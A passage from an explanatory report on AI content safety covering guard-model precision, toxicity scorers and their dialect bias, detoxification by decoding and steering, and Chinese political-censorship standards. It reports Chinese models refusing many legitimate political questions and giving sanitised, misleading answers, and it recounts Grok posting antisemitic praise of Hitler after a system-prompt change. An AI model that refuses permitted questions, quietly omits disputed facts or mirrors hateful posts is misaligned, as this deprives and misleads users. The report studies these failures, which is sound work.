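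Qwen3Guard is the exception in having a category for political sensitivity, but this category is much narrower than social order in AIR 2024. It covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures, and does not mention unlawful assemblies, subversion or cults. On the Qwen team's own set of political requests in Chinese, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 88.6%. Seven guards from other developers scored between 5.7% and 48.3%, probably largely because their developers never meant them to flag such text.

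A guard may still catch some harms that are missing from its category descriptions. Llama Guard 4 covers financial crimes, with fraud, scams and money laundering as examples, so it might well flag an obvious pyramid scheme. Developers can also rewrite its category descriptions in the prompt. In the misuse benchmark, replacing the standard categories with the benchmark's own list raised Llama Guard 4's recall from 83% to 89%. A developer worried about pyramid schemes should therefore try adding a description of them to the prompt before training a new guard.

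### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, which is 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags, about 8%, are right. In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. If one request in ten were harmful, the same filter would be right about 91% of the time.

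This problem is easy to miss in tests because they contain a much higher share of harmful text than ordinary traffic does. In the tests by Ovalle and colleagues, 46% of the requests were harmful. Iris's default setting flagged 11.6% of the safe requests and, judging by its F1 score, caught about 91% of the harmful ones. At the same rates, if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 1% of the flagged requests would be harmful. The real figure would probably be higher, because the safe requests in the tests include deliberately borderline ones.

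A second check can remove many of the false alarms. The next table continues the example by adding a second filter with the same recall and false positive rate. The third row assumes, less optimistically, that the two filters often make mistakes on the same harmless requests, so the second filter also flags 30% of the harmless requests that the first wrongly flagged.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
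|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Both must flag, 30% of false alarms confirmed | 810 | 2,997 | 21% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 990 | 19,880 | 5% |

Requiring both filters to flag a request misses another 90 harmful requests but greatly reduces false alarms. The second filter checks only the 10,890 requests that the first one flagged, so even if each of its checks costs 100 times as much as one by the first filter, the total cost of filtering only about doubles.

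Large developers screen content with a small classifier and use a larger model to review only part of it. OpenAI runs small classifiers that catch nearly everything on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and its internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard then reviews what they find. Safety reasoning of this kind has used up to 16% of all computation in some of its recent launches. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design in which a probe scores everything, and a language model that needs more computation examines only the uncertain cases, whose scores fall between two thresholds.

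When the model also refuses harmful requests, adding a filter works more like the table's last row, since either the filter or the model can stop a request. If each missed 10% of 1,000 harmful requests independently, 10 would get through. If they missed the same requests, 100 would. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that filters tend to miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse, so their misses are not independent.

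Retraining can reduce this overlap. Training Qwen3Guard on more varied examples, both harmful and harmless, raised its recall from 0.24 to 0.89 on requests that the model answered. But the retrained guard flagged 9.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4%.

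## Offensive language

Developers can make a model produce far less offensive language, which should be the easiest of the four harms to filter because it is visible in the text itself. But the automatic scorers that measure it are unreliable. They rate some dialects as ruder than they are and miss abuse in some languages. How often a model swears or insults people also depends on what its developer wants from the product.

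### Vulgar words and derogatory meanings

AIR 2024 lists vulgar language and derogatory comments separately, and text often fits only one of these categories. For example, "The bloody printer has jammed again" is vulgar but belittles nobody, while "People from your village never could read" is derogatory but contains no rude word. A word list catches the first sentence and misses the second, although for most purposes a filter should do the opposite.

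Whether a sentence offends depends on who is speaking to whom, and why, so even a direct insult can be acceptable. Novelists need villains who insult people, reporters may have to quote a minister's outburst, and old friends insult each other for fun. Training a moderation filter also requires many examples of abuse. Some groups have reclaimed slurs that still offend when outsiders use them. The text a model receives often doesn't make the speaker, audience or purpose clear.

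Welbl, Glaese and colleagues argued in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that a model has no identity, so it isn't safe for it to use reclaimed slurs, even where members of the group they target can. They accepted that this approach would be wrong for some applications. The argument is convincing when a chatbot speaks in its own voice, but less so when it drafts dialogue or helps a member of the group write a post.

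People also disagree about ordinary examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to rate tweets in African American English. The workers found 26.9% of the tweets personally offensive, but thought 42.5% could offend someone.

### How toxicity scorers work

For most of the past decade, researchers have measured offensive language with the Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will close it on December 31, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

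Perspective, which Longpre and colleagues used to filter training data, learned from online comments that people had labelled. Jigsaw defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that is likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and described serious problems with it. Jigsaw's definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the labelling instructions required only one of these. The classifier also processes each text without information about the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation, and ignores everything after the first 501 characters.

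The score expresses the classifier's confidence that a comment is toxic, so a comment that scores 0.9 is not necessarily a worse insult than one that scores 0.6. Jigsaw also scaled the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so, as with guard models, a high score is less reliable where abuse is rare. If the scores are accurate for the even mix, a comment from that mix that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic. On a site where only one comment in 100 is toxic, the same score means a chance of about 8%.

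Jigsaw sometimes retrained the classifier without telling its users. When another team rescored a standard set of 100,000 prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 models in a public comparison also changed. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

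### The worst of 25 continuations

The rescored prompts came from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each one in half, and had models continue the first half 25 times. Their main measure is expected maximum toxicity, the average score of the worst continuation:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le i \le k}\; t(c_{p,i})$$

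Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $k$ is the number of continuations for each, $c_{p,i}$ is the $i$-th continuation of prompt $p$, and $t$ is its toxicity score. A second measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose a model continues two prompts three times each. The continuations of the first prompt have toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and those of the second have scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The highest scores for the two prompts are 0.7 and 0.3, so the expected maximum toxicity is their average, 0.5. The toxicity probability is 50% because one of the two prompts has a toxic continuation, although only one continuation in six is toxic and the average of all six scores is 0.25.

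Counting the worst result is reasonable, because a single toxic continuation can upset a user, but the score depends on the number of attempts. If every continuation had a 3% chance of being toxic, 26% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation in 10 attempts, and 53% would in 25. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a later multilingual test, uses 10 attempts, so its figures are not comparable with the original ones.

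In a 2020 test, GPT-2 wrote something toxic at least once for 48% of the harmless prompts, and the much larger GPT-3 did so for 50%. Blocking GPT-2 from using any word on a list of profanities and slurs lowered its rate only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%.

Some newer open-weight models still copy the tone of a prompt. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a toxicity probability of 99.5% for Mistral 7B on toxic prompts. Models explicitly fine-tuned against this behaviour scored much lower.

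### Changing the choice of words

Preference training can reduce toxic output by changing the model's parameters. Other methods leave the parameters alone and act while the model writes. In one of these, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, ran two extra models beside the main one. They had fine-tuned one on clean comments and the other on toxic comments. At each step, all three models give every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the software combines the scores:

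$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

The main model's scores are $z_t$, the clean model's are $z_t^{+}$ and the toxic model's are $z_t^{-}$. The text so far is $x_{<t}$, and $x_t$ is the next token. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In effect, the software multiplies each token's original probability by $(P^{+}/P^{-})^{\alpha}$, where $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the clean and toxic models' probabilities for that token, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

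For example, suppose only two words could come next. The main model gives "idiot" a probability of 60% and "neighbour" 40%. The clean model gives them 20% and 80%, and the toxic model 80% and 20%. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability of "idiot" falls to about 9%, and with $\alpha = 2$ it falls to 0.6%.

Liu and colleagues used a strength of 2 on a larger version of GPT-2. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 52% to 13%. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under another model, rose from 25 to 32. This usually means the writing is less natural, but human raters found it as fluent as before. About 650 toxic comments were enough to match the best earlier method. Jigsaw supplied both the scorer and the comments used to train the extra models, so the scorer was not independent, as in the filtering experiments.

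*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication, found that DExperts reduced the share of outputs with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more from 4.2% to zero. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) tested DExperts on 1,199 especially difficult prompts, and 56% of them still led to at least one toxic completion. The results don't contradict each other, because the first study counted single outputs and the second counted prompts with several chances to fail, but they show that the zero applies only to fairly easy prompts. In the replication, DExperts also took about two seconds per output, which is slow for a chatbot.

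DExperts makes the same adjustment whatever the user is writing, so it also makes a villain's dialogue in a novel more polite. A developer could turn it off for fiction, but would first need to detect which requests are for fiction.

### Shifting the model's internal state

Activation steering, which Li and colleagues used on their models trained with 4chan posts, needs no extra models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, start from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one toxic and one clean. They average the difference between the activations that the two versions produce, and then add a multiple of it while the model writes:

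$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(h(x_i^{\text{clean}}) - h(x_i^{\text{toxic}})\Big), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

$h$ is the activation of one part of the model, $v$ is the direction from toxic to clean, $\sigma$ is how much the activations normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shift. Wang and colleagues shift the activations of only some attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words. They choose the heads that seem to cause toxic output, rather than those whose activations only predict it.

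The next table gives some of their results for Llama 3 8B. A language model graded fluency from 0 to 2.

| Heads shifted | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The strongest setting nearly eliminated toxicity but ruined the writing. Wang and colleagues recommend the setting in the second row, which reduced toxicity by about a quarter with little damage to the writing. On a Qwen model, even the strongest setting barely reduced toxicity. Two people also rated 60 outputs from Llama, and the share they found toxic fell from 24% to 18%. This is a difference of only about three outputs, so it adds little evidence beyond the automatic scores.

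*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) explains that strong steering causes repetition and clumsy sentences by moving activations away from those the model normally produces. Rescaling the activations to their original size helps. Steering can also reduce the quality of text that remains fluent. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports that some steered outputs were less toxic but flatter, less coherent or less closely related to the original text.

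Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to toxicity. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 behaviours, including conciseness and refusal, in three open-weight models. Steering one behaviour significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, which is too small to notice in a single reply but could matter across many.

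The side effects were sometimes asymmetrical. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the steering direction with the refusal direction, a common safety check, did not predict the effect on refusals. Ong and colleagues developed a better check that needs only the unsteered model. It correctly predicted whether the main side effects would be increases or decreases in 68 to 78% of cases.

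### The cost to speakers of minority dialects

In 2019, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. Sap and colleagues point out that in African American English, the second sentence is an inoffensive way of saying the same thing. A classifier they trained on a widely used collection of labelled tweets marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in White-aligned English.

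Errors in toxicity ratings come partly from the people who label the examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The review also cites a study in which a widely used toxicity scorer rated the Twitter accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

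Detoxification can pass these mistakes on to a language model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 and tested how well it predicted harmless tweets. Before detoxification, its perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. The strongest setting of one method raised this ratio to almost 400. A model in that state would be too poor to release, but the gap also grew as Xu and colleagues strengthened the other methods that alter the model's predictions. Human raters found that detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

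Welbl and colleagues found that part of the apparent gap in toxicity between dialects came from Perspective, the automatic toxicity scorer. They gave tweets to a model trained on strictly filtered data and had it continue them. According to Perspective, 22% of the prompts in African American English led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 14% in White-aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity in either group and no clear difference between them. After strong detoxification, most outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms, and many of these mentioned an identity such as "gay".

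Dialect bias persists in systems newer than GPT-2. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for text in African American English, and favoured mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that a popular open toxicity scorer rated African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English on average.

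The direction of the bias can vary. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested text filters for image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. Another filter detected less toxic content when it was written in dialect. Developers therefore can't correct the problem just by raising the threshold for flagging text in every dialect.

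One remedy is to give annotators more context. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that tweets were in African American English, the share of tweets they thought could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Asking them to consider the author's likely race lowered it to 30.1%. Hartmann and colleagues want future scorers to also consider the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation. That would help separate banter and reclaimed slurs from attacks, but it would mean collecting personal data about the people abuse already affects most.

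Steering can also help a model write in a dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open-weight models tended to continue African American English text in standard English. Shifting the models' activations along a dialect direction improved the dialect match about twice as much as the best alternative, and mostly preserved their fluency in standard English. Steering the model would not correct a separate filter that flags the resulting text.

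### Languages other than English

Scores are even less comparable across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Other researchers found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A service that used one threshold for every language would let the Hindi insult through and block harmless German text.

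*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods that work in English are routinely less effective in languages with little training data or complex word forms. These methods can also suppress legitimate mixing of languages, which is normal in many bilingual communities.

Progress is also harder to measure in some of these languages. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared automatic and human judgements of rewritten abusive text in nine languages, and the two agreed less in German and Hindi.

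Rewriting abusive posts can also remove the complaint along with the insult. *AraDetox* (2026) used language models to rewrite harmful Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and in several dialects. The standard versions softened the tone most, while the dialect versions often kept more of the criticism. A dialect version may therefore be better for someone who wants to complain without being abusive, even if it sounds less polite.

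### What developers allow

A model may use offensive language because the company that made it decided it should, at least when a user asks. OpenAI (2025) assigns levels of authority to the rules in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Developers and users cannot override the rules at the highest level, but they can change many defaults. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user asking the model to "roast" them (insult them as a joke). The model should generally do so, because the rule against abuse has less authority than the user's request.

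The Model Spec also treats hateful content separately. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules from February 2025, with one entry for hateful content directed at protected groups and another for abuse. Under another rule, the model should comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content, so it should be able to translate an insult that a user has received, for example.

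Other developers set different limits. Grok 4.3 scores low for offensive language on AIR-Bench Live, probably because xAI chose to allow crude replies. A higher score would not necessarily make Grok better for users who want such replies.

A joke written for a roast, where the target has agreed to be insulted, could be bullying if it were about a classmate. A model can usually distinguish between requests for the two, but it cannot predict whether a user will change the name in a roast joke and post it.

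### Grok in July 2025

Instructions can change a model's behaviour without any new training, as happened with xAI's Grok account, which replies to people on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread online hate, according to an AFP report published by ARY News, *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). Under AIR 2024, most of this would be hate speech rather than offensive language, but instructions can affect both.

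xAI apologised and published an explanation. It traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The update was active for 16 hours. In the statement, which KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes at length, xAI blamed old code that had made Grok susceptible to posts by X users, including extremist ones. The company described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". According to The Decoder, in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before each conversation, had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. xAI removed the code and promised to publish the new system prompt.

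Elon Musk, who runs xAI, gave a somewhat different account. He first wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote on July 12 that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

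Both explanations may be partly right. The timing makes the update the likely trigger, but an instruction to match the tone of other posts did not have to lead the model to praise Hitler. A model trained more firmly against hatred might have copied only the slang, and a filter could have blocked the worst replies. Testing the model without the new instructions could easily have missed the problem, so developers need to repeat their tests whenever the instructions change.

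## Disruption of social order

Developers each set their own limits on offensive language, but in China the state sets the limits on political speech. It also sets the minimum share of forbidden questions a model must refuse and the maximum share of acceptable ones it may refuse by mistake. Chinese models refuse far more political questions than models from elsewhere, and more of their answers are inaccurate. It is hard for any model to judge what disrupts social order, because the law on protest differs between countries.

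### Twelve entries, most of them older than generative AI

The table matches AIR 2024's twelve entries with the nearest risks in GB/T 45654-2025, China's current national standard for generative AI services. The standard's wording comes from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| Entries in AIR 2024 | Nearest risk in the 2025 standard |
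|---|---|
| Subverting state power | Incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system |
| Undermining national unity | Separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability |
| Damaging state interests; damaging the state's honour | Endangering national security and interests, and harming the national image |
| Opposing constitutional principles | None by name |
| Inciting unlawful assemblies, associations, processions or demonstrations (four entries) | None by name, though "social stability" probably covers them |
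| Undermining religious policies; promoting cults; promoting feudal superstitions | None by name |

The standard also covers any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, which brings in much older rules. In 2000, China banned websites from opposing constitutional principles, harming the state's honour and interests, undermining religious policy, and promoting cults or feudal superstitions. In 2005, rules for online news added unlawful assemblies, associations, processions and demonstrations to the list. AI policy largely copied the category from these older rules, and DeepSeek's early user agreement repeated much of their language.

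AIR 2024 did not find this category in any policy outside China, but it compared only AI-related regulations and the policies of AI developers. Criminal law in other countries prohibits some of the same content. Germany, for example, punishes disparagement of the state and its symbols, and many countries forbid calls for violent revolution.

Countries treat other entries differently. China bans the spiritual movement Falun Gong as a cult, while its members practise legally in Canada and the United States. An invitation to a Falun Gong exercise class is therefore forbidden promotion in China but allowed in Canada.

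### The stated reasons and the charge of censorship

The main legal text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 1 lists the regulators' aims, which are to promote the technology's healthy development, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's unofficial translation. Article 3 gives development and security equal attention. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids incitement to subvert state power, according to Sidley's 2023 translation.

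The national standard mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and a popular chatbot can plausibly do both. A false rumour about a poisoned reservoir could reach millions of users in private conversations, where nobody else would see and correct it. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024), a Chinese safety test, argues more broadly that content violating these values can cause moral decay and intensify social conflict.

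The worry about rumours and violence supports some of the rules, but not a ban on harming the national image, because an accurate report about a corrupt minister can harm it. Under a related draft standard on training data, censoring text that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly counts as a safety measure, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text when it published its translation of the draft.

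AIR 2024 describes the pressure on companies to avoid such subjects as censorship. The word clearly fits the rules on the state's honour and image, because true statements can break them. It fits a ban on calls for armed revolt much less well, since many democracies have similar bans. However, Chinese law puts both under the same heading, and a developer that wants to keep its licence to operate has little reason to separate them.

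### From legal duties to test scores

The instruction to "uphold core socialist values" is too vague for an engineer to apply. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a more specific document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It lists 31 risks and explains how to test for them. *CHiSafetyBench* turned the same 31 risks into a test for language models that consists partly of multiple-choice questions.

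The committee's document became the basis for the national standard, which the government issued in April 2025 and which took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but it supports the filing process that public-facing services go through.

The 31 risks concern socialist values (eight risks), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), the rights of other people (seven), and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine (two). The standard sets the following thresholds.

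| Stage | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Choosing a source of training text | Reject it if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Checking training data by hand | At least 96% of 4,000 or more items must pass |
| Checking training data automatically | At least 98% of a sample of 10% or more must pass |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| General test questions | At least 2,000, updated monthly |
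| The model's own replies | At least 90% must contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At most 5% refused |

The main text contains the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass rate for replies. The other figures come from an appendix of reference assessment methods.

The limit on sources applies to a whole website, dataset or supplier. If a developer samples 1,000 pages from a website and finds that 60 (6%) break the rules, it must reject the whole site, including the pages that comply. If only 40 break the rules, the developer can use the site but must still filter it. A large foreign newspaper might well pass because most of its pages are about football, weather and business, while a small site on human rights in China would almost certainly fail. The rule would thus remove the most detailed accounts of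 a subject and leave passing mentions of it.

The keyword list must have at least 200 entries for each of the eight risks to socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums total 2,500, and the developer can choose what the other 7,500 entries cover. As with obscenities, a word list can't reliably distinguish between uses, because a historian and an organiser use many of the same words.

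The rule for replies has the greatest effect on the model itself. The standard requires testing the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a developer can't pass by filtering the replies of an unrestricted model. At least nine in ten raw replies to the test questions must be acceptable, which requires training.

Developers must also detect unlawful inputs, publish the rules for dealing with them, and suspend service to anyone who keeps entering them. A model that runs on a phone needs its own keyword module, which must be updated whenever the phone is online. Suspending a user is a system-level safeguard, but it relies on the same classifiers as the filters.

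The numbers did not visibly change in 2026. China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1 and contains its first article on AI, which calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring, safety supervision and support for research. *AIR-BENCH Live* searched for new rules from 2024 to 2026 and used six clauses from China's internet regulator, but most of the risks it added to the taxonomy concern security and synthetic media. In May 2026, CSET thought it was unclear how far China could enforce the standard's stricter parts, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

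### What the cap on refusals does

A model that avoided politics altogether would fail the Chinese test, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. In this respect the standard is better designed than AIR-Bench, which includes no questions that a model should answer.

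The assessment can only roughly check whether a model stays within the cap on refusals. It draws at least 300 acceptable questions, and a model tested on 300 can refuse 15 and still pass. A model that refuses 7% of such questions in the long run would pass about one test in ten by luck. The developer also writes the questions and can choose easy ones, which probably matters more than luck.

The cap does not let users discuss those subjects freely. A reply to an acceptable question about China's political system must still avoid harming the national image, and under the standard, developers should make answers conform more closely to "mainstream perception". A developer risks failing one test if the model refuses and another if it criticises the government, so the safest choice is to train the model to give the official account.

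A smooth summary of a disputed event that omits the dispute may be worse for the user than a refusal. A user who is refused knows that an answer is missing and can look elsewhere, while a user who reads the summary may not notice the omission. Most safety tests measure refusal rates, which do not detect this kind of censorship.

### How Chinese models answer political questions

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares the refusals and answers that models from China and elsewhere gave to 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, and their replies were shorter and less accurate. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3%.

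Pan and Xu conclude that differences in technology and target market can't fully explain the gap between Chinese and other models. A generally weak model should also do badly on less sensitive questions, but the gap shrank when they tested those. All the models did worse in Chinese than in English, though the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between countries of origin.

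The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reached a similar result in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that DeepSeek's repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. This ratio doesn't show how common such replies were, since 4% against 1% and 80% against 20% both give a factor of four. CAISI may also be biased, because it belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI. Its result is more believable because Pan and Xu, who work at universities and used different questions, found a gap in the same direction.

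On AIR-Bench Live's prompts about social order, by contrast, Chinese models refuse no more often than several American ones. The two results are compatible because the AIR-Bench prompts request help with openly harmful acts, which many developers train their models to refuse, whereas Pan and Xu asked political questions that non-Chinese models usually answer. Training a model to refuse questions about past protests doesn't necessarily make it refuse to help start new ones.

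### Separating the weights from the service

A chatbot's refusal to answer a question may come from the model's parameters (weights) or from a filter around the model. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app saw it begin answering questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and then replace the text with an apology. Evidently, a filter had removed what the model had written. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) places such controls in a longer history that includes China's national firewall and censorship in the messaging app WeChat.

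When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can separate refusals caused by training from those caused by the company's filters. They run the model on their own computers, without the filters, so any refusals must come from training. They then put the same questions to the hosted service. Suppose the downloaded model refuses 30 of 100 questions and the service refuses 55, including the same 30. Something in the service must account for the other 25. The filters may also block some of the first 30, so 25 is a minimum.

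CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the narratives it found came from the models themselves. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) collected many politically sensitive prompts that a local copy of DeepSeek's R1 would not answer but other models did. Both results are to be expected from a standard that tests a model's raw replies. They also mean that someone in Brazil or Kenya who downloads such a model gets part of China's political censorship with it.

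### Retraining DeepSeek R1

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of R1 trained further on subjects that China censors, to stop it censoring replies. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 questions in several languages, and people and language models judged whether the replies were evasive or sanitised. In a smaller version of the model, the share of censored replies fell from about 80% to less than 1%. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, which suggests that the original model had much of the relevant information and that training had suppressed it.

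Perplexity chose the topics, trained the model and ran the test, so the near-zero figure may understate censorship on subjects it didn't think of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), by Rager, Wendler and colleagues, reports an automated search for subjects that models avoid. In that search, R1 1776 generally resisted censorship, but a compressed version gave refusals in line with Communist Party positions. The retraining had apparently suppressed the old behaviour without fully removing it, as preference training did with toxicity in GPT-2.

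The experiment also weakens the Chinese regulators' position, because the standard can require a company to train political refusals into a model but can't ensure that the model keeps those refusals outside China once the company has released the weights.

### Censorship that arrives with the training data

A model can absorb censorship from its training data even if its developer adds none. Censors remove posts and articles from the Chinese web, and state media publish enormous amounts of text, so even an unfiltered copy of it is one-sided. A model trained on that copy would learn the official account of many events because that account is the most common.

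*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. Its classifier distinguished sanitised from unsanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy. If errors are equally common in both directions, the classifier would label 9% of an unbiased model's replies as sanitised, so comparisons between models or conditions are stronger evidence than any single percentage. The study also warns that censorship meant for people inside China can reach Chinese speakers abroad.

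A paper in *Nature* reached a similar conclusion, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. Its case study of Chinese media identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. The evidence suggests that China's control of information may also affect models built elsewhere, but does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

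Fortune contrasts this with Anthropic's claim that Claude is politically even-handed, which the company supports with a 94% score on its own test. That test mainly covers disputes in American politics, so the score is weak evidence of how even-handedly Claude answers questions in Chinese about Chinese history. Balancing the training data could help, but a developer would need independent Chinese text, and censors have removed much of it. Guard models don't solve the problem either, since Qwen3Guard's political category covers false political claims, not missing facts.

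### How incitement law differs

International human rights law also limits political speech, but it sets a high threshold. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. The UN's Rabat Plan of Action (2012) proposes six factors for deciding when such speech is serious enough to be a crime:

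- the social and political context
- the speaker's position and influence over the audience
- the speaker's intent, for which carelessness is not enough
- the content and form of the speech, including how direct it is
- its extent, meaning how public it is and how many people it reaches
- the likelihood of harm, including how soon it could happen

American law restricts even less speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

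Both tests depend on a person's effect on an audience, and a conversation with a chatbot has no audience yet. The Rabat factors concern what the user does with the text afterwards, when the model is no longer involved. China's categories are easier to automate because they depend much more on the subject and attitude of the text. For example, a classifier can learn to spot criticism of the state.

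### A leaflet for a march without a permit

Suppose a user writes, "Make me a leaflet telling everyone to meet in the main square at noon on Saturday and walk to the town hall. They're closing our hospital. We don't have a permit." The user doesn't say which country they are in. The six factors of the Rabat test are useful for checking how much a model can know, although the test would not normally apply here because the leaflet doesn't attack a national, racial or religious group.

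| Factor | What the request reveals |
|---|---|
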